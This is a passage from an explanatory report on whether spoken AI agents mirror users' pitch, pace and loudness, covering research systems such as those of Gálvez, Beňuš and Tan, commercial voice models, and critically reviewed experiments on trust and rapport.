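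The English version of the system copied the user's actual speech rate and loudness, within a range that the researchers had found to sound natural. If the user spoke too quietly, the agent used the lowest normal volume so that it remained audible. Copying actual values would work badly for pitch, because men's and women's voices differ too much in pitch. The Spanish and Slovak versions copied only speech rate, and they followed relative changes in the user's rate rather than its actual value.

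### The percentage rule

Gálvez and colleagues extended the relative method to pitch and intensity. For each feature, their system calculates

shift = policy × (current value − baseline) ÷ baseline

The current value is the average over the user's latest turn, and the baseline is the same user's average over an earlier stretch of speech. The policy is 1 for a mirroring agent, 0 for a static agent and −1 for a disentraining agent, which moves in the opposite direction to the user. In the researchers' example, the user's baseline is 4 syllables per second and the current turn averages 4.8, an increase of 0.8, or 20%. The last column below assumes an agent that normally speaks at 5 syllables per second.

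| Agent | Policy | Shift | Resulting pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 1 | +20% | 6.0 |
| Static | 0 | 0% | 5.0 |
| Disentraining | −1 | −20% | 4.0 |

The mirroring agent ends up 1.2 syllables per second away from the user's pace, compared with 0.2 for the static agent, because its rule matches changes in the user's pace (synchrony) without accounting for the gap between their paces (proximity).

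The researchers limited the shifts to 25% for speech rate, 10% for pitch and 5% for intensity, in either direction. They chose these caps by ear, to keep the voice natural and free of glitches. For an agent that normally speaks at 5 syllables per second and 220 Hz, the caps allow changes of up to 1.25 syllables per second and 22 Hz. A 5% increase from 60 decibels is 3 decibels, which doubles the physical power of the sound because the decibel scale is logarithmic, although listeners hear only a modest increase.

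Users' variation stayed within these limits in about 91% of turns for speech rate, 92% for intensity and 84% for pitch. The agent's pitch therefore changed less than the user's in roughly one turn in six. Before the experiment, the researchers synthesized 11,978 audio files and compared the changes they had requested with the ones they got. Pitch was almost exactly right and intensity was fairly accurate, but speech rate was less precise.

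### Choosing a baseline

The rule depends heavily on what counts as the user's normal voice. Participants in this experiment first played a short practice game with a static helper, and their average in each game, including the practice one, was the baseline for the next.

An agent built this way matches a change in the user's voice only while the change is recent. Suppose a player averages 4 syllables per second in practice and then speaks at 4.8 for the rest of the session. A mirroring helper with a default of 5 would talk at 6 throughout the first real game. In the second, the baseline would be 4.8, and the helper would drop back to 5 even though the player hadn't slowed down.

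Matching is harder for a company answering calls from strangers, because it has no practice game. In the airline example that opened the report, the mirroring agent sped up from 5 to 5.7 syllables per second, a rise of 14%. Under the percentage rule, that rise would be right for a caller speaking at 6 syllables per second only if she usually spoke at about 5.3. The agent can't determine her usual pace from her first sentence. If it used an average of 5 as everyone's baseline, it would speed up by 20% for her, and it would do so on every call if she always talks fast. Airlines could store a voice baseline for each customer, but many customers would probably object to that more than to a mismatched pace.

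Speech rate is also easier to measure in a laboratory. Participants pressed a button to speak and had to choose from a few set phrases. Gálvez and colleagues checked 200 recordings and found a hesitation in only one and small departures from the wording in 6.5%. Ordinary callers pause, restart and say "um", which lowers the measured rate even when they speak quickly between pauses. An agent that matched the measured rate might therefore slow down for a caller who was flustered and in a hurry.

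### Why some researchers exaggerated the shifts

*Prosodic entrainment and trust in human-computer interaction* (Beňuš, Trnka and colleagues, 2018) used a similar rule in a Slovak adventure game set in a school of magic. Two owl-like advisers gave the player conflicting advice, one mirroring the player's voice and the other shifting away from it. The baseline was fixed for the whole game and came from an oath at the start, when players read sentences aloud, answered easy questions and finished proverbs. The researchers also corrected the measured speech rate for pauses and for the kinds of vowels and consonants in each sentence, because syllables per second is an imperfect guide to how fast speech sounds.

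In pilot tests, the players' voices varied so little from turn to turn that the two advisers sounded almost the same. If a player's pitch rises by 2%, the mirroring adviser's pitch rises by 2% and the other's falls by 2%, a difference few people would notice. The researchers therefore kept the direction of the shifts but enlarged them according to the following table.

| Change in the player's voice | Shift in the adviser's voice | Typical enlargement |
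|---|---|---|
| 1–3% | 7% | 3.5 times |
| 4–6% | 12% | 2.4 times |
| 7–10% | 15% | 1.8 times |
| 11–15% | 18% | 1.4 times |
| 16–21% | 22% | 1.2 times |
| More than 22% | 25% | 1.1 times at most |

The last column, calculated for the middle of each range, shows that the boosted adviser amplifies the smallest changes the most. For a player who usually speaks at 200 Hz, a 2% change is only 4 Hz, which could easily come from the wording of a sentence. The adviser would still raise its own pitch by 7%.

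Beňuš and colleagues found a link between the advisers' voices and the players' choices only with the boosted shifts, which suggests that an agent matching people by natural amounts may change its voice too little to affect them. But turning every small change in a player's voice into a clear change in the adviser's is closer to overaccommodation than to the loose matching that people do, so results from one kind of agent may not hold for the other.

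### Amazon's listening test

In the work described so far, researchers altered a finished synthetic voice. In *Analysis and Utilization of Entrainment on Acoustic and Emotion Features*, Tan, Kargas and colleagues (2022) built mirroring into the synthesizer itself. Most of the team worked on Amazon's Alexa assistant. They had two professional speakers act out 250 dialogues, about six hours of speech, including calls for roadside help and a friend's advice on a résumé.

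Their synthesizer normally predicts the pitch and length of every speech sound from the text. The mirroring version also calculates how far the user's turn departs from that user's average. It then scales its predictions so that the agent's turn departs from the agent's average to the same degree. The sentence keeps its melody but moves up or down as a whole. The scaling factor must stay between 0.7 and 1.3, a much wider range for pitch than Gálvez and colleagues allowed.

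The system measures departures from a speaker's average pitch in standard deviations, to account for how much each speaker usually varies. Suppose a man's pitch averages 110 Hz with a standard deviation of 10 Hz, and he speaks one turn at 120 Hz. An agent with an average of 210 Hz and a standard deviation of 25 Hz would then move to 235 Hz. His pitch rises by 9% and the agent's by 12%, but both rise by one standard deviation. Under the percentage rule, the agent would have moved only to about 229 Hz.

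Listeners heard a recorded user turn followed by the agent's reply, with and without mirroring, and chose the more appropriate and natural reply. Over 3,500 judgements, listeners preferred the mirroring version by 2.9% (p = 0.06). This was significant at the threshold of 0.1 that the researchers had set, but not at the usual 0.05. The preference is tiny in any case, and the listeners had no stake in the conversation they heard.

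A second version mirrored emotion. It estimated nine emotional qualities of the user's turn, such as anger, stress and happiness, and averaged them with the emotion that suited the agent's words. Listeners showed no preference for it (p = 0.66). An agent that answers an angry customer in a partly angry voice is unlikely to sound more appropriate. Tan and colleagues suggest that emotions in conversation follow a more complex pattern than matching, and later developers seem to have reached the same conclusion.

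### How a model can learn to mirror

In a speech-to-speech model, a caller's delivery can affect the reply without a separate program to measure it or a written rule. Developers might train such a model to predict what comes next in recorded conversations. If people in the recordings tend to answer loud speech loudly, the loudness of one turn helps predict the loudness of the next, and a model that predicts well will use that pattern. Later training on human ratings could strengthen or weaken this tendency, depending on which replies the raters preferred.

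A model that only imitated human dialogue would probably mirror pace faintly. Levitan and Hirschberg found a correlation of 0.15 for speech rate, so when a speaker departs from her average pace by one standard deviation, the best simple prediction is that her partner will depart from his by 0.15 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.6 syllables per second for both, a model that had learned only this pattern would speed up by 0.09 when the caller sped up by 0.6. An agent following the percentage rule would speed up by about the full 0.6. In the dialogues that Tan and colleagues recorded, the correlations for pitch and pace were close to zero, so a model trained on those dialogues would hardly follow the user from turn to turn.

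That is a rough guide, because a real model uses much more than the average of the last turn. It may have learned to mirror only in some situations, and outsiders can't work out which ones from the training data. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) states only that the data include public information, material from partners, and contributions from users and human trainers. It doesn't say how much of this is recorded conversation.

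With the percentage rule, anyone who can read the program can see whether the agent mirrors, and setting the policy to zero stops the mirroring. A developer can also leave out the optional matching step in the dialogue system *PRISM*. A speech-to-speech model has no such step. Any tendency to mirror is spread across the same parameters that make its speech fluent, and its developers may not know the tendency exists.

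Developers can tell the model to keep a steady pace whatever the user does, but it is unclear how well that would work. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live*, a guide for developers, says that written instructions to yield when interrupted "do not provide precise control" over when the model stops speaking. Instructions about mirroring are unlikely to be more precise. Giving the model only a transcript of the user's speech would prevent mirroring more reliably, but the agent would also miss distress and sarcasm in the user's voice. Developers could also process the agent's audio to even out its pace and loudness, but this might flatten the emphasis that makes speech easy to follow.

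Under the percentage rule, an agent averages the user's speech over a finished turn and adjusts its next reply. A full-duplex model, which listens while it speaks, could change its delivery halfway through a sentence, so a researcher who compared averages for whole turns might miss the change. It can also adapt its timing, by leaving longer pauses for a hesitant speaker or murmuring "mhmm" while the user talks. A user may find such an agent attentive even if its pitch and pace never change, so a study of mirroring in these systems would have to distinguish adaptation in timing from adaptation in pitch and pace.

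### What OpenAI and Google say about their agents

OpenAI released GPT-Live in ChatGPT in July 2026 and opened it to outside developers in September. GPT-Live-1.1 followed on 19 November, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report. Both versions are full-duplex, and most of what OpenAI has announced about the first concerns timing. Many times a second, the model decides whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call another program, but none of these decisions concerns how the voice sounds.

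OpenAI's system card says the models can follow "pauses, interruptions, and changes in pace" and then decide whether to respond or keep listening. This most likely means that a caller who slows down to think gets more time to finish. The models might also slow their own speech in reply, which would be mirroring, but OpenAI doesn't claim that they do.

Users can also ask a voice agent to change its pace. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* (2026) reports that people who find GPT-Live too fast can ask it to slow down. Google's Gemini Live also adjusts on request, and Android Authority describes a demonstration in which a student asks it to talk faster so that she can hear the answer before class. This differs from mirroring because the agent responds to what the user asks for, not how the user speaks. The change may even take it further from the user's own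 pace, as when a fast talker wants slow directions. The user also knowingly chose the change, which removes most of the worry about hidden influence.

Developers who build on GPT-Live have more control. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) says they can set the agent's tone, pace and style in written instructions. The prompting guide's basic template specifies a warm voice and an unhurried pace for every caller. Another example instruction has the model speak at about half its usual speed by lengthening syllables, without adding long silences. The guide describes no setting for matching the user's voice. A developer could presumably write "speak as fast as the caller does", and people outside the developer's company would have to test the agent to find out.

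When the companies do describe a voice that responds to the user's, they usually mean complementary adaptation. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* describes GPT-Realtime-2 as speaking calmly while resolving a problem, empathetically to a frustrated user, and in an upbeat tone when confirming that something has worked. 9to5Google's *Gemini Live native audio more widely rolling out on Android* reports that Gemini Live takes the user's intonation, rhythm and pitch into account, and that it might answer a stressed person in "a calmer, more measured voice". Stressed people often speak faster and at a higher pitch, so the agent's voice would diverge acoustically from theirs.

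When the user is calm, an agent that mirrors them is easy to confuse with one designed to sound calm. The second agent will resemble a calm caller but not a stressed one, without copying either. Someone who studied only relaxed conversations could wrongly conclude that it mirrors people.

Google's *Advanced audio dialog and generation with Gemini 2.5* lists a feature named "affective dialog", which responds to the user's tone of voice because the same words can lead to different conversations when people say them differently. The description is vague about how the response changes. The model could use a gentler voice, match the user's tone, or keep its usual voice and change only its words, for example by offering sympathy when it detects sadness.

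| System | What its makers describe | Is it mirroring? |
|---|---|---|
| Card-game helpers (Gálvez and colleagues) | Voice shifts by the same percentage as the user's | Yes, by an explicit rule |
| Alexa research system (Tan and colleagues) | Pitch and timing depart from average as far as the user's do | Yes, by an explicit rule |
| GPT-Live | Timing follows the user; pace changes on request or by the developer's instructions | Not documented |
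| GPT-Realtime-2 | Empathetic with frustrated users, calm while solving problems | No, complementary adaptation |
| Gemini Live | Possibly a calmer voice for a stressed user; speed changes on request | No, complementary adaptation |
| Gemini 2.5 "affective dialog" | Responds to tone of voice | Unclear |

The clearest cases of mirroring are research systems, while the commercial ones are either complementary or undocumented. Commercial agents may still mirror their users, because a model can acquire the habit in training without its makers intending it or mentioning it in an announcement. OpenAI says that GPT-Live uses a fixed set of voices in ChatGPT and has safeguards against imitating real people, but those safeguards concern voice cloning and don't rule out mirroring.

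### What the published tests measure

Developers publish many test results for their voice models, but these give little evidence of whether a model changes its delivery to suit the user. A model could do well on all the tests described here in a voice that never varied. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 beat an earlier model, GPT-Realtime-2.1, by 30 percentage points on Full Duplex Bench, which covers pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and short listening sounds. Other tests measure whether the agent completes a customer-service task or calls the right software tool after a hesitant request. GPT-Realtime-2 did 15.2% better than GPT-Realtime-1.5 on Big Bench Audio, which OpenAI presents as a measure of "audio intelligence".

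OpenAI also had people compare GPT-Live with the older Advanced Voice Mode in five- to ten-minute conversations, and they strongly preferred GPT-Live. But the new system also interrupts less, gives better answers and has remastered voices. Any of these could explain the preference, so it isn't evidence that people like being matched.

Customers' testimonials are even weaker evidence, but one suggests that callers adapt to the agent. Yelp's chief technology officer says that since the company began using GPT-Live-1 to answer calls to restaurants, callers have been "speaking fuller, more natural sentences". OpenAI chose the quotation to promote its product, however, and gives no figures to support it.

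The safety tests in OpenAI's system card include whether the model responds well to users who show signs of emotional reliance on it, a harm that vocal mirroring might contribute to. The card reports no test of mirroring itself, and OpenAI has published nothing on whether its agent mirrors. The listening test by Tan and colleagues is more relevant because it compared the same replies with and without mirroring, but it dates from 2022 and used a synthesizer that followed an explicit rule for mirroring.

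## Experiments on whether people take advice from a mirroring agent

In the most direct tests of mirroring and trust, researchers gave people two talking helpers, programmed one to mirror their voices, and counted whose advice they took. The results conflict. English speakers in New York preferred the mirroring helper, Slovak women preferred one that did the opposite, and people in Buenos Aires showed no consistent preference. Because the researchers decided which helper would mirror, these experiments are better evidence of causation than recordings of human conversation. But they involved few people and old synthetic voices, and some results depend on how the researchers analysed the data.

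### How the card game works

Rivka Levitan devised the game for a doctoral thesis in 2014 by adapting the children's card game Go Fish. In the version that Gálvez and colleagues used, the player and the computer start with seven cards each. The player asks the computer for all its cards of one rank, such as nines. She earns 10 points for each card she gets and 100 for completing a set of four. If the computer has none, she has to "go fish", drawing from the deck and losing 50 points.

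On each turn, the player must ask one of two helpers which rank to request, as she can't pick it herself. In the English version, players read that the helpers, Bobby and Freddy, could see the computer's hand and that one would give bad advice more often than the other. The instructions also included the sentence "Your role in this game is to decide who to trust." In fact, the game kept their advice equally good.

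The program keeps a running score for each helper. Advice that wins cards adds 1 point per card, advice that completes a set adds 5, and advice that makes the player go fish subtracts 15. The penalty is large because players in an early trial minded losing points much more than they enjoyed winning cards. Each time a player asks for advice, the helper suggests the rank that would bring its score closest to zero.

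Suppose Bobby's score has reached 8 after several good suggestions. Asking for nines would win one card and take his score to 9, asking for kings would complete a set and take it to 13, and asking for fours would make the player go fish and take it to −7. Bobby recommends fours, because −7 is closest to zero, and then gives good advice until his score has climbed again. Freddy follows the same rule, so neither stays ahead for long. The computer gets a new hand after every turn, so players can't work out what it holds.

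Under this rule, players who leave a helper after bad advice will tend to switch back and forth between the two, because both eventually give bad advice. This switching could hide a mild preference for one of the voices.

### Pilot studies in three languages

In 2016, Levitan and colleagues reported three pilot studies. Players completed three games of 15 turns, and the researchers counted how often the players asked each helper for advice. They also calculated a weighted score in which later turns counted for more, on the theory that trust takes time to develop.

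| Pilot | Players | What the other helper did | Effect of mirroring on requests for advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19 | Changed pace and loudness at random | More requests (p < 0.001) |
| Spanish | 14 | Moved its pace away from the player's | Slightly fewer (p < 0.1) |
| Spanish | 12 | Kept a constant pace | No significant effect |
| Slovak | 10 | Moved its pace away from the player's | Fewer (p < 0.05) |
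| Slovak | 10 | Kept a constant pace | No significant effect |

The English result is the strongest evidence in favour of mirroring, but the comparison was odd because the other helper's pace and loudness varied at random within a natural-sounding range. It might have been slow and loud on one turn and quick and quiet on the next. Players were less likely to call the mirroring voice "annoying" (p = 0.002), perhaps because they liked that it followed them, or perhaps because they disliked a voice that kept changing for no reason. The English pilot had no helper with a constant pace and loudness, so it can't separate these explanations.

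The Spanish and Slovak pilots compared the mirroring agent with an ordinary one and found no significant effect of mirroring. A company would care about this comparison because its alternative to a mirroring agent is usually an ordinary one rather than one that speaks erratically. With ten or twelve players, however, the researchers could have detected only a large effect.

The English helpers had male voices and the others had female ones, and the systems also followed different mirroring rules, as the previous section described. Levitan and colleagues acknowledge that any of these differences could explain the results, so the experiments don't establish that English speakers like mirroring and Slovaks don't.

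### Conflicting advice in a Slovak adventure game

Beňuš and colleagues tested 32 Slovak speakers, 18 women and 14 men, with the wizard game and exaggerated voice shifts described in the previous section. Players heard both owls before each choice, so they could compare the two voices. The game never revealed which advice was better, and players couldn't go back to try the other option. Good or bad luck on one turn therefore couldn't influence the next, as it could in the card game.

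Players followed the disentraining owl more often than the mirroring one (p = 0.001). Women accounted for most of the difference, while men showed no strong preference. The effect was weaker when the researchers gave more weight to later decisions (p = 0.04).

The first p-value is probably too small because the test appears to use two scores for each player, one for each owl. A player who followed one owl in 20 of the 37 decisions must have followed the other in 17, so the second score adds no information. A test that seems to use one score per player found a difference between women and men (p = 0.017), which makes the sex difference more believable than the overall preference. Eight players did not finish because of problems with the game, but the researchers report that the findings hold for the 24 who did.

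Women who followed the disentraining owl's advice more often also said they liked the owl more and thought its advice was better. Yet women showed no preference for its voice when the researchers asked directly, even though the experiment varied only the voice. People may respond to a voice without knowing it, or the questionnaire answers may just reflect the women's memory of their own choices.

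The last decision in the game had the highest stakes, because pulling the wrong lever could kill the player's character. Of the 24 players who reached it, 14 followed the mirroring owl and 10 followed the other one. Beňuš and colleagues speculate that a preference for disentrainment comes early and automatically, while a preference for mirroring takes time to develop. A split of 14 to 10 could easily be chance, so this idea would need to be tested in another experiment.

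Players who scored higher on openness to experience, a personality trait that includes a liking for variety, also favoured the disentraining owl more (p = 0.02). It was the only one of five personality traits significantly linked to this preference.

Mehlman and colleagues (2026) still cite the finding about women as evidence that mirroring by an agent is "not universally beneficial". The finding reasonably supports that modest claim, but it comes from 18 women, most of them probably students, who heard exaggerated shifts. Both owls also had female voices, so the experiment can't show whether women dislike being mirrored or whether people of either sex dislike being mirrored by a voice of their own sex. There was also no static owl, so the women may have liked the contrast without objecting to mirroring itself.

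### Four sessions in Buenos Aires

Gálvez and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, testing 98 speakers of Argentine Spanish between December 2015 and November 2017. Players earned about $4.50 an hour, plus up to the same amount again depending on their points. After the practice game, each played three games of 15 turns with two helpers, Amanda and Eugenia. One helper's normal pitch was 10% lower than the other's so that players could tell them apart. The researchers varied which helper mirrored the player, so that a preference for one name, face or pitch could not be mistaken for a preference for mirroring.

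Each player got one of two formats at random. In the "mirrored" format, one helper's voice became more like the player's and the other's became less like it by the same amount. In the "against-static" format, one helper's voice adapted and the other's never changed. The experiment ran in four sessions, and the results of each guided the choice of which features to vary in the next.

| Session | What the adapting helper mirrored | Share choosing it over its opposite | Share choosing it over a static helper |
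|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pace | 173 of 345 (50.1%) | 142 of 330 (43.0%) |
| 2 | Pace, pitch and loudness | 180 of 315 (57.1%) | 193 of 405 (47.7%) |
| 3 | Pitch and loudness | 204 of 390 (52.3%) | 214 of 420 (51.0%) |
| 4 | Pitch and loudness, while moving away in pace | 156 of 330 (47.3%) | 186 of 405 (45.9%) |

If the voices made no difference, each share should be close to 50%. Only two of the eight clearly differ from 50%. Players preferred a static helper to one that mirrored their pace, and they preferred a helper that mirrored all three features to one that moved away from them on all three. The p-value calculated from the counts is about 0.013 for both results, slightly weaker than the "p < .01" reported for the first.

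These tests treat each turn as independent, but a player who asked Amanda last time may ask her again out of habit. The researchers so also modelled whether players stayed with the same helper from one turn to the next, allowing for differences between players. In this model, mirroring pace lowered the chance of staying by about ten percentage points in the first session, significant only at the 10% level. Mirroring all three features in the second session raised it by about 14 points, significant at the 5% level.

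The second session most resembles the Slovak adventure game, because in both, one helper mirrored pace, pitch and loudness and the other did the reverse. The Argentines preferred the mirroring helper, while the Slovaks preferred the disentraining one. This might be because the shifts were larger in the Slovak game, or because the tasks and languages differed. The share of women among the players could also explain it, but Gálvez and colleagues did not test this. Their models include the player's sex only as an influence on how often players kept any helper, mirroring or not.

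As a rough summary of the first three sessions combined, players chose the mirroring helper over the disentraining one, which did the opposite of mirroring, in 557 of 1,050 turns (53.0%). They chose it over the static one, which did not adapt, in 549 of 1,155 (47.5%). Chance could plausibly produce either figure, even if every turn were independent.

The fourth session came closest to testing a real prediction. Gálvez and colleagues used their earlier results to design a "tailored" helper that mirrored the player's pitch and loudness but moved away from the player's pace, because mirroring pace had seemed to do harm. They kept pitch mirroring despite some discouraging results, because pitch and loudness tend to rise together in natural speech. Players chose this helper slightly less than half the time in both formats, and neither result was significant. If researchers had understood the effect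 well enough to design for it, it should have appeared here.

### Loudness, pitch and one bad piece of advice

Shares of choices don't measure how much mirroring a player heard. A player who spoke in a monotone would have heard nearly the same voice from a mirroring helper as from a static one. So Gálvez and colleagues also measured "exposure", the size of the helper's shift on each turn, and tested whether players who had just heard a larger shift were more likely to keep that helper. They pooled the against-static games from all four sessions, for a total of 1,456 turns from 45 players.

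| Change | Effect on the chance of keeping the helper | Compared with one bad piece of advice |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more loudness mirroring | +3.5 points (p < 0.05) | 22% as large, in the opposite direction |
| One standard deviation more pitch mirroring | −2.8 points (p < 0.1) | 17.8% as large, in the same direction |
| One standard deviation more pace mirroring | −1.6 points (not significant) | – |
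| Advice that made the player go fish | −15.8 points (p < 0.01) | – |

The researchers compare the effects of mirroring with the effect of bad advice, which makes the numbers easier to grasp, and they call the mirroring effects "far from negligible". Their estimates could equally be read as showing that advice matters much more than voice, since it would take about four and a half standard deviations of extra loudness mirroring to make up for one suggestion that sent the player fishing.

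The shifts were tiny. Judging by the coefficients reported before and after standardizing, one standard deviation of exposure was about 3% in pitch and 1.4% in loudness, or roughly 7 Hz and a little under one decibel for a voice at 220 Hz and 60 decibels. Most people can barely notice a one-decibel change in loudness, so either players are remarkably sensitive to a voice that follows theirs or the estimate reflects something else.

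The effect of bad advice also changed from session to session. In the against-static games, going fish lowered the chance of keeping a helper by about 9 points in the first session and 20 in the fourth. The 3.5-point effect of loudness would be nearly two-fifths of the first session's figure and less than a fifth of the fourth's. In the mirrored format, bad advice had no measurable effect on players in the first two sessions.

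### Problems with the evidence

The loudness result has a p-value of about 0.03 and the pitch result about 0.09. The pooled analysis contains four such estimates for vocal features, and neither result meets the threshold of 0.0125 set by a standard correction for four tests. The individual sessions yield another 27 estimates of the effect of exposure, of which five are significant at the 10% level, compared with about three expected by chance. Loudness mirroring had a positive effect in the second and third sessions but not in the fourth, when the helper also moved away from the player's pace. Gálvez and colleagues infer that the effect of one feature depends on the other features. They may be right, but we would also expect noise to produce an effect that appears in some groups of twelve players and not in others.

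The researchers also didn't control exposure. They assigned the rule, but the size of each shift depended on how much the player's own voice had changed. A player who speaks louder because she is sure she has found the smarter helper will hear a louder reply, but she would probably have kept that helper without it. There is some evidence that trust affects how people speak. In *Trust-UBA* (2020), researchers gave one virtual assistant a high score and another a low one. This led people to trust the first one's abilities more, and their speech rate also appeared to differ between the two assistants. If trust changes how people speak, a mirroring agent's voice will reflect their trust even if mirroring doesn't increase it.

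The researchers also discarded 98 of the 294 games, 93 because the player switched helpers fewer than three times and five because the player switched at least twelve times. They reasoned that someone who never compares the helpers, or who changes constantly, isn't trying to find the better one. This makes sense for the first game, when only four of the 98 players asked the same helper on all 15 turns. By the third game, 26 did, and the researchers suggest that some players saw each game as a continuation of the last. Those players may have already decided which helper to trust, in which case the analysis left out the people who trusted one helper most firmly. Gálvez and colleagues report that their results hold under looser limits, but even those exclude every game without a switch.

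The earlier Spanish pilot probably used the same people as the first session in Buenos Aires, since it also varied only pace and had groups of 14 and 12 players. In the 2016 analysis, mirroring did slightly worse than disentrainment and no differently from a static voice. In the 2020 analysis, which left out 33 of the games, it did no differently from disentrainment and worse than a static voice. If these are the same players, which comparison showed an effect depended on the choice of method, and the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence.

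Some members of the same group have criticized the conversation itself. In *Testing the effects of acoustic/prosodic entrainment on user behavior*, Gauder, Reartes and colleagues (2018) point out that players could only ask for advice and helpers could only give it. People use their voices differently for questions and answers, so copying the melody of a question into an answer might produce misleading results. For example, a player's pitch may rise because she has put the helper's name at the end of her question instead of the beginning. A mirroring helper would then recommend nines in a higher voice, which might make it sound less certain. Gauder and colleagues built a version of the experiment that can apply different rules to different kinds of utterance, and piloted it in Argentina.

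The voices were also poor by current standards. Gálvez and colleagues used a statistical synthesizer built from one professional speaker's recordings, and could adjust only the voice's average pace, pitch and loudness. Beňuš and colleagues, who used the same type of synthesizer, suggest that adapting the melody within a sentence might have had more effect. Players may have paid little attention to changes in a voice that sounded artificial throughout.

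Finally, both games asked players to work out which helper was more able. A change of pace is almost no evidence of ability, as explained in the first section, so mirroring may be least likely to affect this kind of trust. A test of trust in a helper's benevolence would need helpers that might have a reason to mislead the player, such as a commission on her choices.

Levitan's *Developing an Integrated Model of Speech Entrainment* (2020) describes a field with many "unexplained negative results" and findings too vague to guide the design of mirroring systems. The assessment is candid, since Levitan invented the card game and worked on the three pilots, the Slovak adventure game and the Buenos Aires sessions.

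### Trust ratings at the University of Washington

A later study has too little data to support the finding about pitch, though its results appear to agree with it. For a master's thesis, *Developing a Framework for Metrics and Evaluation*, Ciaglo (2023) built software to test how mirroring affects listeners' impressions and tried it out online. Participants recorded a few sentences about the weather, heard a synthetic reply, and rated the speaker's trustworthiness from 1 to 7, but did not have to act on any advice. The reply's pitch and loudness could each move towards the participant's voice, move away from it or stay the same, which made nine combinations.

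Ciaglo collected 77 ratings and kept 27 of them, three for each combination, from 11 people. Ciaglo concludes that mirroring pitch alone lowers trust, as in Buenos Aires, and that mirroring both pitch and loudness produces the most trustworthy voice. The second conclusion doesn't match the ratings, in which mirroring both features averaged 6.3, the same as no adaptation. The mistake seems to come from the statistical model, whose estimate for mirroring both features (3.8) looks like an interaction term. An interaction term has to be added to the separate estimates for pitch (−2.6) and loudness (−1.6), which gives about −0.4, slightly worse than no adaptation.

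The finding about pitch depends on which ratings Ciaglo kept. The three kept for pitch mirroring alone averaged 3.7. The ten discarded for the same condition averaged 6.3, higher than the 5.5 average of the four discarded ratings of an unadapted voice. Ciaglo had good reasons to discard them, including distorted or muffled recordings and replies that hadn't followed the participant's pitch properly. One participant had uploaded silence and rated the reply 7 out of 7. But because the discarded ratings suggest the opposite result and outnumber the kept ones by more than three to one, the finding can't count as a replication. Ciaglo more fairly describes the work as a proof of concept for the software.

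### Tests with modern voices

Nobody appears to have repeated the advice games with a modern synthetic voice. Recent experiments share some features with those games, but none both varies mirroring and measures whose advice people take.

In *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions*, Hackney, Sora-Cardenas et al. (2026) used a current commercial synthesizer to clone the voices of people who had scored very high or very low on extraversion. Each of 146 students listened to two of the voices reading a passage about job burnout. If people prefer speakers similar to themselves, outgoing students should have preferred an outgoing voice, but the students' own extraversion had no significant relation to how much they liked the first voice they heard (p = 0.15). The recordings were fixed, so the voices did not adapt to the listeners, and the students rated their impressions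 without having to rely on the speaker for anything.

An experiment on timing is more suggestive, although it didn't test mirroring. In *Hear You in Silence* (2026), researchers had an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model vary the pace of its replies to suit the context, not to copy the user's voice. When people asked it for career support, they reported more affective trust, the kind that rests on feeling cared for, than they did in an agent that always replied quickly. Their trust in its competence didn't change. One participant found the advice more convincing because it hadn't come at once. This shows that the delivery of an agent's replies can change affective trust without changing trust in the agent's competence, which is the only kind the card game measured.

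A proper replication would need many more people. To have a good chance of detecting a preference of 53% over 47%, researchers need about 2,200 independent choices. That would take about 50 players with 45 turns each, or about 260 players if choices by the same player have a correlation of 0.1. Gálvez and colleagues found it costly to bring people into a laboratory and recommended moving such experiments online. That should be easier now that a speech agent can run in a web browser, although the recordings Ciaglo discarded suggest that many participants will have bad microphones.

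## Experiments on rapport, liking and learning

People sometimes rate an agent that matches their voice as warmer or more attentive than one that doesn't. But in many of these experiments, the agent also paid compliments or adjusted its wording, and at least one research team compared the matching voice with one designed to avoid matching. There is little evidence that vocal matching alone makes an agent more likeable.

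### Robots that students teach

Nichola Lubold and colleagues built agents that students teach to solve maths problems. People often learn by explaining, and the researchers expected students to learn more if they felt rapport (a sense of connection and harmony) with the agent they taught. *Producing Acoustic-Prosodic Entrainment in a Robotic Learning Companion to Build Learner Rapport* (Lubold, 2018) describes the whole series of experiments.

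In the first, which the team published in 2015, four undergraduates taught an on-screen agent called Quinn. Lubold tried three ways of matching Quinn's pitch to theirs. One copied the melody of the student's last turn onto Quinn's reply. Another kept the reply's own melody but shifted it to the student's average pitch. The third flattened the reply into a monotone at that average. Then 174 online raters listened to short exchanges and scored the rapport between student and agent from 1 to 5.

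Moving the melody scored 3.74 and copying it 3.73, compared with 3.56 for Quinn's ordinary voice and 3.35 for the monotone. Moving the melody therefore improved on the ordinary voice by 0.18, or about 0.16 standard deviations, which wasn't significant. Copying the melody made Quinn sound less natural, probably because the melody of one sentence seldom fits another. Moving the melody did score significantly higher than the ordinary voice when Quinn spoke second and raters had just heard the pitch it was matching (p = 0.03). The method of matching made more difference in exchanges that included small talk, so Lubold combined matching with friendly talk in later experiments.

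In those experiments, students taught one of three robots. Quinn, now a LEGO robot with an iPod for a face, was taught by 48 undergraduates. Nico, a small humanoid, was taught by 72 pupils aged about 11, and Emma, a robot of the same type, by 48 pupils aged about 13. When the robots talked in a friendly way, they praised the student and said "we" instead of "I". Quinn matched the student's average pitch immediately. Nico moved towards it over about eight exchanges and started again with each new problem. Emma did much the same with both pitch and loudness.

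| Robot and outcome | Impersonal talk | Impersonal talk, matching voice | Friendly talk | Friendly talk, matching voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn: rapport | 5.04 | – | 5.27 | 5.36 |
| Quinn: social presence | 4.69 | – | 4.27 | 4.75 |
| Nico: rapport | 4.2 | – | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Nico: learning gain | −0.04 | – | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Emma: rapport | 4.1 | 3.9 | – | 4.4 |
| Emma: learning gain | 0.31 | 0.04 | – | 0.36 |

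Social presence is the feeling that the robot is real and paying attention. The learning gain is a student's improvement between two tests divided by the largest possible improvement, so a student who rises from 40% to 70% has a gain of 0.5. The Nico figures combine separate averages for boys and girls.

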